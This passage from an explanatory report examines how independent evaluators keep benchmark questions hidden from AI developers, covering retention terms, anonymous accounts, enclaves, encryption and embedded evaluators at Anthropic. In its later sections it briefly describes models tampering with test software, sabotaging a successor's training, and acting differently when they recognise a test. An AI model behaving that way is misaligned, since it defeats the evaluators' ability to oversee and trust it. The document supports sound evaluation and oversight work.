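The rules cap the cost of a semi-private run at $10,000, but ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 cost about $17,000 to $48,000 (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

ARC Prize watches for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private sets. Developers can train on the public tasks, so if the gap between the two scores narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. This check stops working when a test becomes too easy. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all score 98.5% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, which leaves almost no room for a gap.

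When outside teams submit their own systems, ARC Prize accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results differ by no more than 10 percentage points for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 or 15 for ARC-AGI-3. The ARC-AGI-2 limit looks too strict. On 120 tasks, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about nine points, so a legitimate result could easily exceed the limit by chance.

A biosecurity evaluator could sort its questions in a similar way. It might publish a few harmless examples and send most of the rest through the API. It would hold back questions that are dangerous in themselves or that reveal what it suspects, so it could not use them to test a closed model.

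### Counting exposure by developer

Scale AI, which sells training data to AI companies and also ranks their models, adopted a stricter rule in 2024. According to *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), a model normally qualifies only if no model from the same developer has received the test prompts before, because the developer may have those prompts in its API logs. Scale AI can make an exception for major launches where it thinks the risk is low, but it shows those scores in grey with a warning. Scale Labs still stated the basic rule in March 2026.

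The rule uses up questions quickly. Scale AI's first private sets had roughly 1,000 examples each, according to *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*, and testing a developer's model once could make a whole set unusable for that developer's later models. ARC Prize is more lenient and tests successive models from the same company on the same semi-private set.

An evaluator that follows Scale AI's rule can still compare a new model with its predecessor, if both are available, by sending the same fresh questions to both at once. This exposes no more questions than testing one model would.

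The first-encounter rule doesn't make the tester independent. Bansal and Maini argue in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that companies like Scale AI have a conflict of interest because the developers they rank are also their customers.

### Getting zero data retention in writing

ARC Prize insists on zero data retention, so it had no timely result for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic had released the model with compulsory 30-day retention, and ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on it, as the newsletter The Batch reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Other evaluators tested the model anyway. ARC Prize's *Results* now include scores for Fable 5 but not the retention terms. In September, Anthropic began to offer some customers temporary zero data retention on the Fable models, which may be how ARC Prize got its scores.

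Refusing to test may have worked for ARC Prize because developers like to advertise a good score. A developer has less reason to make concessions to an evaluator that might publish a warning about virology, but that evaluator can at least point to competitors' terms. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that, by August 2026, OpenAI was planning to keep offering zero data retention on its most advanced models, while Anthropic required retention.

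Developers give some evaluators zero data retention, as OpenAI has done for pre-release tests. The evaluator should settle several details before sending any questions.

- **Eligibility.** Anthropic might not count testing for a public report as internal business use, which is all that its temporary offer on the Fable models covers. The evaluator should get written confirmation that its work qualifies.
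- **Settings.** OpenAI lets customers switch zero data retention off for a single project, so the evaluator needs to check the project that its key belongs to. Anthropic sets retention by workspace. An evaluator that turns retention on to reach a newer model should test older models from a separate workspace.
- **The model's age.** For older models, Anthropic normally deletes API text within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. For Covered Models, 30 days is the minimum.
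- **Temporary copies.** Even with zero data retention, OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate results from a prompt on its processors for up to 24 hours, so that it can answer similar prompts faster. If a request runs in the background, OpenAI stores the response on disk for about ten minutes.
- **Withdrawal.** If OpenAI withdraws zero data retention from a customer, it may keep the text in encrypted logs that its staff may not read unless the law requires it. Anthropic can withdraw its temporary offer in response to misuse, and a biosecurity test can look like misuse.

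Automated misuse checks still run. If Private Safety Processing flags an account, the customer can appeal by choosing to share relevant information with OpenAI. An evaluator might therefore have to reveal some of its secret questions to OpenAI to prove that its work was legitimate.

If the developer insists on retaining the text, the evaluator can ask to hold the encryption keys and receive a record of who opened it. Anthropic offers both to eligible organisations. It charges nothing for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but a customer that keeps the text in its own cloud account pays the cloud company for storage and data transfer.

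None of these terms lets an outsider verify deletion, because the API returns the same answer whether or not the server keeps a copy. An auditor could inspect the retention settings and search the main database, but that wouldn't rule out a backup, a debugging file or a copy that someone made earlier. The evaluator should therefore treat every question it sends as exposed, even with zero data retention.

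### Using an account that does not name the evaluator

An evaluator can also test a released model through an ordinary customer account that doesn't carry the evaluator's name. This gives it access to the public product without announcing the test. If it also sends similar questions from its named account, it can check whether the developer treats the two accounts differently. Portland's inspectors checked ride companies in this way.

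The evaluator can split a batch of 200 questions at random between the two accounts and send 100 from each. It shouldn't send the same questions from both, because anyone who searches the logs could match the text and link the accounts. If the model normally answers 60% of the questions correctly, the difference between the two scores has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The evaluator could therefore detect that the developer had replaced the model with a much weaker one, but would miss a small adjustment.

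An evaluator that applies honestly for zero data retention has to say who it is, so it must usually choose between hiding its identity and limiting how long the developer keeps its questions.

Evaluators with an ordinary account also can't test unreleased models or versions with fewer safeguards. This limit matters most in the fields where they look for dangerous abilities. When the testing company Vals AI tested Fable 5 in June 2026, the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 93.18% when the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. The lower score is useful to someone who wants to know what customers get, but neither score shows how much science Fable 5 knows.

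The legal risk depends partly on how the evaluator hides their identity. A researcher who opens an account under their own name and pays with their own card hasn't lied, although the developer may recognise the name. Inventing a company is riskier because OpenAI's terms of use require accurate registration details. The terms also forbid customers to bypass its safety measures, so testing those measures may breach them even from an honest account. The most likely penalty is a closed account, which the evaluator couldn't contest without revealing their identity. A developer could also sue for breach of contract or, in some countries, invoke laws against computer misuse.

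*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that developers make two promises to reduce this risk. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue good-faith safety researchers who follow rules for disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbour would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. Developers already ran researcher access programmes, but these let companies pick their own critics. The paper proposed having independent bodies such as universities vet researchers, or giving suspended researchers a transparent appeal.

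Developers have since adopted parts of this. Anthropic in 2024 and OpenAI in 2025 opened bounty programmes that pay outsiders for finding ways around their safeguards. Participants must apply or be invited, so the developer knows who they are. HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026, but it protects researchers only when the company whose system they are testing has adopted it. There is little public evidence that any large developer has made both promises in full.

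Even the full proposal might not protect an unannounced test, because researchers may have to register to get the protection. An independent body could solve this by vouching for an account without telling the developer which evaluator was using it.

### Buying access from a cloud company

Some cloud companies host other developers' models under licence. An evaluator using such a service has its account, contract and bill with the cloud company. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for hosting these models, the developers have no access to the accounts where their models run, to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and answers. This is a stronger promise than most evaluators can get from a developer directly, though an outsider can't verify it either.

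Anthropic's retention rule for Covered Models applies on every cloud, but where the stored text ends up depends on the product. It stays with Amazon on Amazon Bedrock and with Google on Google Cloud's Agent Platform. Claude Platform on AWS, a separate product from Bedrock, sends the text to Anthropic, which handles it as it does for direct customers. For Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic explains how to turn retention on but doesn't say that the text stays with Microsoft.

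Where the text is stored doesn't determine who may read it, so the evaluator should ask the cloud company who reviews flagged requests and what the developer learns about customers. Amazon has required first-time users of Anthropic's models to describe their intended use, and an honest answer could reveal that the customer is an evaluator.

The cloud company may have its own interest in the tests. Google, for example, hosts Claude and also trains the competing Gemini models. An evaluator that uses Google's cloud to hide its questions from Anthropic gives them to Google, so it should treat them as exposed when it next tests Gemini.

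Cloud access normally covers only released models with their usual safeguards. The cloud company may also configure a model differently, so results from its service may not hold for the developer's own API.

### Rationing a set of 1,000 questions

Suppose the evaluator has 1,000 secret virology questions, uses 200 in each round of testing, and never reuses one, so the set lasts five rounds. It assigns questions to rounds at random in advance so that the rounds are about equally hard.

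Five rounds can pass quickly. Based on the dates in ARC Prize's results, the table shows what would have happened if the evaluator had tested every new Claude model from June 2026.

| Model | Date | Unused questions after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 800 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 600 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 0 |

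The evaluator would have run out of questions in less than four months, before Claude Haiku 5.5 was released in October and Fable 5.2 in November. If it had tested only the Fable models, it would have had 400 questions left after Fable 5.2, enough to last until about April 2027 at the same pace of releases.

Smaller rounds would make the set last longer but give less precise results. With 200 questions and a true success rate of 60%, a score has a margin of error of about seven points. The difference between two rounds' scores has a margin of nearly ten points, so the evaluator could miss a substantial change between models. Sending all 1,000 questions at once would cut the margin on a single score to about three points but leave no unused questions for the next model.

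The evaluator can use fewer questions by recording which ones each developer has received. A question that only Anthropic has received is still new to OpenAI, so the same 200 questions can go to several developers in one round, provided they don't pass from one company to another through a contractor or a public leak. Giving each of four developers its own 200 questions would use up 800 in one round.

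If a run crashes, the evaluator can repeat it with the same questions, because reusing a question within a round exposes nothing new. After the round, the evaluator retires all 200 questions. It can share harmless ones with the developer to help fix a fault, or keep them to compare with fresh questions in a later check for leaks.

To keep testing indefinitely, the evaluator has to write 200 new questions for every round. If paying one expert to write each question and another to check it cost $300 in total, a round would cost $60,000. These figures are only illustrative, but replacing questions could easily cost more than running the model.

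Mixing unrelated requests, or decoys, into a test can make it harder to recognise. Three decoys for every secret question would turn a round of 200 questions into 800 requests, which costs little if they are short. Long tasks cost much more. One of ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra cost $26,098, and adding three equally long decoys for each task would bring it to about $104,000. The decoys should resemble a plausible customer's work, because questions copied from a well-known benchmark would mark the account as a tester's.

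Decoys mainly disguise metadata, such as the timing and volume of requests. They do little to hide the questions, because a misuse classifier can still flag each virology question on its own, and anyone with access to stored text can search it by subject. Anthropic traced the distillation campaigns even though one proxy service had mixed their traffic with other customers' requests. Decoys are therefore most useful with zero data retention, when only the metadata remains.

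## Testing on machines the developer does not control

An evaluator that tests through an API has to treat every question it sends as exposed. It could reuse its questions if the model ran somewhere the developer couldn't read them. This is easy when anyone can download the model's weights. For a closed model, the developer could give a copy of the weights to a government or a neutral third party, run the model inside protected hardware, or compute on encrypted data. Each option is technically harder than the one before, and the public trials of protected hardware have used only small models.

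### Open weights

An evaluator testing an open-weight model has its own copy of the weights. If it also owns the machines, nobody else sees its questions, though it has to trust the software that runs the model. If it rents the machines, it also has to trust the cloud company.

CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in this way in April 2026, on cloud GPUs (the processors that run most AI models), so it could use tests that it keeps from developers. On the public SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 74% of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of moving software from one programming language to another, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The two tests measure different skills, so the wider gap doesn't prove contamination. But DeepSeek's model matched US models about two months old on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to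 report, and only matched one about eight months old on CAISI's suite, which CAISI had fixed in advance.

An evaluator that runs a model itself may set it up badly and underestimate its abilities. CAISI guarded against this by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The largest open models are expensive to run. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, takes up 1,561 gigabytes. The cloud company Hyperstack ran it in July 2026 on 32 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs for a total of $64 an hour, or about $10,750 a week. Occasional tests cost less through a company that already hosts the model, but that company then receives the test questions. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a simulated cyberattack using 100 million tokens costs $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek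 V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, but UK AISI did not use the developers' own services for the open models, so its actual costs may have differed.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a closed model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) reported that they had run only a selective set of cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they did not explain. UK AISI planned to test it like other open models once the weights were out.

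Private tests of open models reveal little about closed ones. On UK AISI's cyber tests, the leading open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Testing open models also can't show whether a particular closed model hides its skills, or whether its developer changed it after a test. Evaluators can still rehearse on open models, for example to find out how hard their questions are without exposing them.

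### Copies for government testing

The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Claude 3 Sonnet for dangerous nuclear knowledge in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. The pilot later moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

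Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has said publicly who held the weights. Amazon could have hosted the model on classified machines without giving NNSA a copy of them. The test questions presumably contained classified information, so only people with clearance could have read them. NNSA had to trust that it was testing the same model the public used, and Anthropic had to trust whoever ran the machines.

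An evaluator with secret tests can still help a developer fix a fault if it is willing to write a second, less sensitive account of what it found. After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, written at a classification level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier for nuclear conversations. It could not show NNSA its users' data, so it generated hundreds of artificial prompts from NNSA's examples, and NNSA checked the results. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. In real use, it also flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East.

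Government institutes disclose little about where they run their tests. CAISI announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, including unreleased ones, and that developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards. Its new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support testing in classified environments, but CAISI did not say in the announcement whose machines are used or who holds the weights. UK AISI describes closed models as accessible only through interfaces the developer controls, which suggests it usually tests them that way.

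A US executive order of June 2026 set up classified tests of cyber skills. It asks participating developers to make their most capable models available to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. Making a model available could mean handing over a copy of the weights or just an API key. The White House finalised the testing framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to hand over key documents.

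### Theft and the neutral third party

A thief could copy a file the size of Kimi K3's weights in about 21 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, and the developer could not get it back. Every extra holder of the weights also gives attackers another target and makes a leak harder to trace. METR's security incidents, described earlier, show why a developer might hesitate to give a copy even to a careful evaluator.

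In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights so that it could keep its benchmark secret. They say that some evaluators have received weights for work that requires looking inside a model, but that most of these evaluators had close ties to the developer.

A neutral third party could hold both sides' secrets. The developer would send it the model's weights, and the evaluator would send it the questions. The third party would then run the test, report the score and delete everything. Machine-learning contests such as ARC Prize's already do something similar by scoring entrants' submitted systems on a private test set.

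With a frontier model, both sides would have to trust the third party's security and its promise to delete what they gave it. The third party would also need enough computing power, and the developer would have to adapt software built for its own machines. An inspector could instead supervise a separate set of machines in the developer's data centre. This would avoid having to adapt the software, but the inspector would be relying on a building the developer controls.

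The US already has organisations that might do this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors under the executive order. They have secure facilities, and because their contracts restrict outside work, they do not depend on developers' money. However, their dependence on the government would make them less neutral in a dispute between a developer and an agency.

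### How a test works inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave could replace much of the trust in a third party with trust in hardware. Cloud companies sell enclaves to customers who don't want the cloud company to see their data. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that no software can read out, including the software of the machine's operator. An enclave test combines ideas from Trask and colleagues' paper and from Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*:

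1. The developer or the evaluator starts the enclave. The chip creates a new key for encrypting the memory.
2. As the software loads, each layer computes a hash of the next one, from the firmware up to the program that will run the test. The enclave also creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to it, and a matching secret key that never leaves it.
3. The chip signs a report containing the hashes, the public key and a random number that the evaluator has just supplied. This step is called remote attestation. The manufacturer's certificate shows that the signature came from a genuine chip, and the random number shows that the report is new.
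4. The developer and the evaluator each compare the hashes with those of software that they have inspected. Any change to the software would change its hash.
5. The developer encrypts the weights and the evaluator encrypts the questions and scoring code, so that only this enclave can decrypt them.
6. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave decrypts the material, runs the test and releases the agreed output. It then shuts down, and the chip destroys the memory key.

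In Schnabl and colleagues' notation, the developer performs step 5 by computing

(*k*, *c*) ← Encapsulate(*pk*) and *c*_M ← Encrypt(*k*, *M*).

The developer encrypts the model *M* with a one-time key *k* to produce *c*_M, and encrypts *k* with the enclave's public key *pk* to produce *c*. The developer sends *c* and *c*_M to the enclave, which uses its secret key to recover *k* from *c* and then uses *k* to decrypt the model. Someone who intercepts both messages can't read either.

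In *Attestable Audits*, the enclave releases a single overall result, with a signed statement that ties it to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The model's hash can also help show later which model took the test. In *Double Blind Evals*, the two sides agree beforehand who gets the output.

Both sides need to know what the software does, because the enclave protects any program it runs, including one that leaks data. But the developer's code for running the model may contain trade secrets, and the scoring code may show what the evaluator suspects. Trask and colleagues suggest letting each side black out parts of its code. An automatic check would confirm that the hidden parts use only approved basic operations, such as adding arrays of numbers, and none that can send data out.

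### Trials of enclave testing

OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for computing on data that its owners don't want to share, ran a small trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The trial used an enclave on Microsoft's cloud with one Nvidia H100 GPU. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for UK AISI's secret tests. Each side also supplied a fake version of its material in the right format, so a researcher could write the test code without seeing the original.

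The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the material, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and most of the rest was spent writing the test together and getting it approved. Both sides could read all the test code, and the model's architecture was visible, so the set-up would have hidden the questions from Anthropic but not the evaluator's method.

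Schnabl and colleagues measured the drawbacks in 2025. They ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, in an Amazon enclave that could not use a GPU. They compared this run with the same compressed model on an ordinary processor and with an uncompressed version on a GPU, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| | Enclave without a GPU | Ordinary processor | Ordinary GPU |
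|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Score on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The paper's enclave tests cost about 48 times as much as its GPU tests. The paper reports a ratio of 21.7, but that figure matches the price of the ordinary processor. Most of the extra cost comes from the lack of a GPU, since the enclave only about doubled the cost of using a processor. At 1.84 tokens per second, a million tokens would take more than six days.

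Newer enclaves can include a GPU, which Schnabl and colleagues expected to reduce the overhead to as little as five times the normal cost. For both of its trials, OpenMined cites a much smaller figure from Nvidia, a slowdown of less than 5% on the H100.

The first trial with real secrets on both sides came in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outsiders had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts from MLCommons, an industry body that makes AI benchmarks. The prompts covered dangers such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in a local context. In AVERI's test, its staff decrypted and judged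 the model's answers. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the answers.

The technical report, *Double Blind Evals*, lists several weaknesses. Google's code for running Gemini included proprietary parts, and rewriting them with open software would have taken too much work. AVERI therefore could not have all the code inspected or checked against the approved list, and it accepted this limitation. Outsiders also could not build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, because the build process uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

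The evaluators therefore relied on Google's good faith more than the design is meant to require. The trial's setup protects well against an accidental leak into training data, which is probably the more common problem. It protects less well against a developer that sets out to read the tests, because some of the code that handled the prompts was not examined and Google itself vouched for the machine.

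Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was also small enough for a single H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3's weights alone would fill at least 20 H100s. Trask and colleagues name large clusters of enclaves as the next step. The 2024 trial had already raised the concern that the timing of messages between GPUs in a cluster could leak details of the model's design. CAISI's *Announcement* (2026) of a research agreement with OpenMined in March suggests that the US government also wants to develop these methods.

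### Who controls the chip and the building

An enclave is meant to keep data unreadable unless the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer work together. This protection depends on the hardware having no flaws, and researchers keep finding them. Schnabl and colleagues cite two recent attacks. In BadRAM, a tampered memory module misreports its size, so that two addresses lead to the same place and the host can reach protected data through the second address. In Heckler, the host sends the enclave malicious interrupts, which are signals that make a processor stop and deal with something else.

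Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new firmware. The attestation report includes the firmware's security version, so an evaluator can refuse to send its questions to a machine with outdated firmware. Other attacks target the report itself. TEE.fail, published in October 2025, used a device placed between the processor and its memory to extract signing keys from Intel servers, and an attacker with such a key could forge a report for an enclave that offers no protection. Intel and AMD do not promise to stop such physical attacks.

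Enclaves are least able to stop an attacker with time, skilled staff and unsupervised physical access to the hardware. A developer that owns the data centre could be such an attacker, and in the Gemini trial the same company owned both the model and the data centre. Moving the enclave to another company's data centre would protect the questions better, but it would give that company, which might be a competitor, physical access to a machine holding the developer's weights.

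Using enclaves from several manufacturers does not solve this. Schnabl and colleagues point out that running the same test on several kinds of hardware makes the result more trustworthy, because readers can choose which attestation to believe. It also makes the secrets less safe, since a flaw in any one machine could expose them.

Whoever launches and pays for an enclave can turn it off, so an evaluator that fears an interruption should host the enclave itself. A developer that hosts it also knows when the test starts and how long it runs, even if it can't read the test's contents. The developer still chooses which weights to load.

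### Encryption without special hardware

Cryptography can hide parts of a test even if nobody trusts the chip. The simplest example is a hashed answer key. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes this for tests on sensitive subjects such as bioterrorism. The evaluator publishes the questions but replaces each correct answer with its hash. Anyone can then hash the model's answer and check whether the two hashes match, but they can't read the correct answer from the published hash.

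Hashing works only for short answers with one accepted wording. It also fails if there are few possible answers, because an attacker can hash them all. Four options take at most four tries, and a million take about 12 days on one machine, even if the hash is deliberately slowed to one second. Since the questions are public, a developer can still train on them or pay experts to answer them.

Two other methods can also hide the questions. In secure multi-party computation, several computers each hold a share of every secret number, and no share reveals anything on its own. For example, 7 could be split into 52 and 55, which add up to 107, if only the last two digits of the sum count. To add two secret numbers, each computer adds its own shares. Multiplying them requires the computers to exchange messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for every token. The secrets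 are safe unless too many of the computers' owners collude.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it. The evaluator would encrypt a question, and the developer would run its model on the encrypted text and return an encrypted answer that only the evaluator could read. The developer would keep the weights and still see the metadata. Because its misuse filters could not read the traffic, the developer would be reluctant to offer a version of the model without safeguards.

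Both methods are far too slow for frontier models. In 2023, PUMA, a multi-party computation system, needed about five minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a million tokens would take nine and a half years. Later systems may be much faster, but published performance figures for either method on frontier-size models are hard to find. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists multi-party computation among the technologies that OpenMined's infrastructure draws on, but both of OpenMined's trials with AI developers used enclaves.

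Zero-knowledge proofs, which are sometimes offered as a solution to the same problem, mainly protect the developer. They let a developer prove, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced a result. The developer still runs the model and can read the questions. Schnabl and colleagues describe zero-knowledge proofs as orders of magnitude slower than their own approach.

| Method | Are the questions hidden from the developer? | Are the weights hidden from the evaluator? |
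|---|---|---|
| Hashed answer key | No, only the correct answers | Yes, if the developer runs the model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | Yes |
| Secure multi-party computation | Yes, unless too many participants collude | Yes, on the same condition |
| Homomorphic encryption | Yes | Yes |
| Secure enclave | Yes, if the hardware and software are sound | Yes, on the same condition |

### Long tests with tools and internet access

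Many of the most important tests, in which an AI agent works with tools for hours, fit easily on an evaluator's own machines. In UK AISI's simulated cyberattack, for example, the agent moves through an artificial company network of about 20 computers, using up to 100 million tokens. An evaluator can run an open-weight model and the whole network in one place. A government could do the same with a copy of a closed model in a classified facility, though presumably without access to the live internet.

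An enclave makes this harder because an agent has to send commands to its tools and read the results. If the tools run outside the enclave, data must be able to leave it, which the developer wants to prevent. The developer could protect the weights by limiting how much data leaves. At roughly four bytes per token, a run of 100 million tokens produces at most about 400 megabytes of text, or less than 0.03% of a file the size of Kimi K3. A limit of that size would allow the run but make it impractical to smuggle out the model, though the evaluator would learn a good deal about how the model behaves.

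To protect the evaluator's secrets, its software can encrypt the messages between the enclave and the tools, but the machine's operator can still observe their size and timing, which may reveal that an agent is attacking a simulated network. Putting the tools inside the enclave would hide more, but the enclave would then need room for the entire simulated network, and both sides would have to approve much more software.

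Enclaves would need additional checks while a cyber test is running to stop a model that tampers with its test software. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make these tests safer because the hash would no longer match after tampering and the machine would stop at once. But by their own description, the chip measures the software as it loads, and someone could change it afterwards if the system allowed logins. A monitor of the kind that Anthropic now requires from its testers could run inside the enclave and send its alerts to the evaluator.

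An enclave can't keep a test private once the agent uses the live internet, because a search for a particular virus or software flaw may reveal what the test is about. The evaluator can copy the necessary web pages into the test environment beforehand, but then it can't measure how the agent handles the live internet.

Encrypted computation is currently too slow for agents. At PUMA's speed, a run of 100 million tokens would take about 950 years.

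## Testing from inside the company

In a secure enclave, the evaluator keeps its questions secret but learns little beyond the model's answers. An embedded evaluator can read training records and talk to staff, but usually works on the company's laptops and networks, where the company can record what the evaluator looks at.

The arrangement spread in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic committed in September to hosting embedded evaluators. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they can watch a model develop during training, speak directly to employees and check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September cites supportive posts from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and from Elon Musk.

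### What a test of the finished model misses

On 29 September, Apollo Research argued for embedding evaluators inside AI companies, using OpenAI's Hugging Face breach as its main example of a danger that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught. A misaligned model that only the company's staff are using could also tamper with the training of its successor.

Apollo Research adds that many dangers depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. An evaluator with only an API key can't find out whether the company's monitors cover every internal use of the model, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. Evaluation awareness is another reason to test from inside the company. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, records of its ordinary work there may be better evidence than another staged test.

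These arguments show that outsiders need more access, but not that access is enough. OpenAI's own staff had this access and still missed warning signs before the breach or failed to act on them. An embedded evaluator would at least add people who have no launch date to meet. Apollo Research also had an interest in the outcome, since it was already working to become an embedded evaluator, and it signed an agreement with OpenAI seven weeks later.

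### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had started giving METR access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and they can use roughly the same internal tools as the staff who assess risks for Anthropic. The article does not list the systems they cannot use. Customer data is probably excluded, because even the AI Evaluator Forum's letter allows that exception.

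METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, but it decides what falls within them. Anthropic says it can't publicly share some information, such as compute and training details. It wants evaluators to study such material and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

The published terms cover what METR may see and what it may publish, but none appears to limit Anthropic's monitoring of METR's searches, messages or database queries. The private contract may contain such a limit, and there is no sign that Anthropic has misused anything it recorded. Still, an evaluator should assume that it is monitored as an employee would be unless its contract sets different terms.

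Workplace systems commonly allow an employer to record the following. Anthropic has not said which of these records it keeps on METR.

| What the evaluator does | What the company can record | What a reader of the record could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the internal chat for an executive's name | The search terms and the time | Whom the evaluator suspects |
| Queries a database of training runs | The query and the rows it returned | Which model and which weeks are in question |
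| Asks the company's own AI model to analyse data | The prompt, the data and the answer | Intermediate results |
| Interviews an employee | The calendar entry and door records | Who the witness is |
| Drafts the report on a company laptop | Each saved version | The conclusions, before they are final |

In an API test, the developer can see what the evaluator asks the model, but when the evaluator works inside the company, the developer can also see what it asks about the company. Those questions reveal more if the company's leaders are the suspects. Evaluators need to be particularly careful when they use the developer's AI model for their own work. Anthropic gave METR free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis, so Anthropic's servers presumably processed part of METR's reasoning about Anthropic.

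Anthropic would be careless to record nothing, because six outsiders who can read its training secrets are an attractive target for thieves. Attackers had already stolen an API key from one METR researcher in March. An evaluator is more likely to persuade a developer to limit who may read the records than to stop recording.

### The assessment of 5 November 2026

Three weeks after the announcement, METR published the first large product of its work inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, or about 27 person-weeks in total. They conducted about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI.

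Nine of the eleven weeks had passed before Anthropic announced its terms, so the assessment is an imperfect test of them. As written, the assessment's redaction right was also broader than the one in the October terms, since it covered any non-public information and those terms mention only set categories.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave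 1.4.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't dispute it as they can those numbers. METR quotes Anthropic's explanation that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR printed a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Another expert might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same material.

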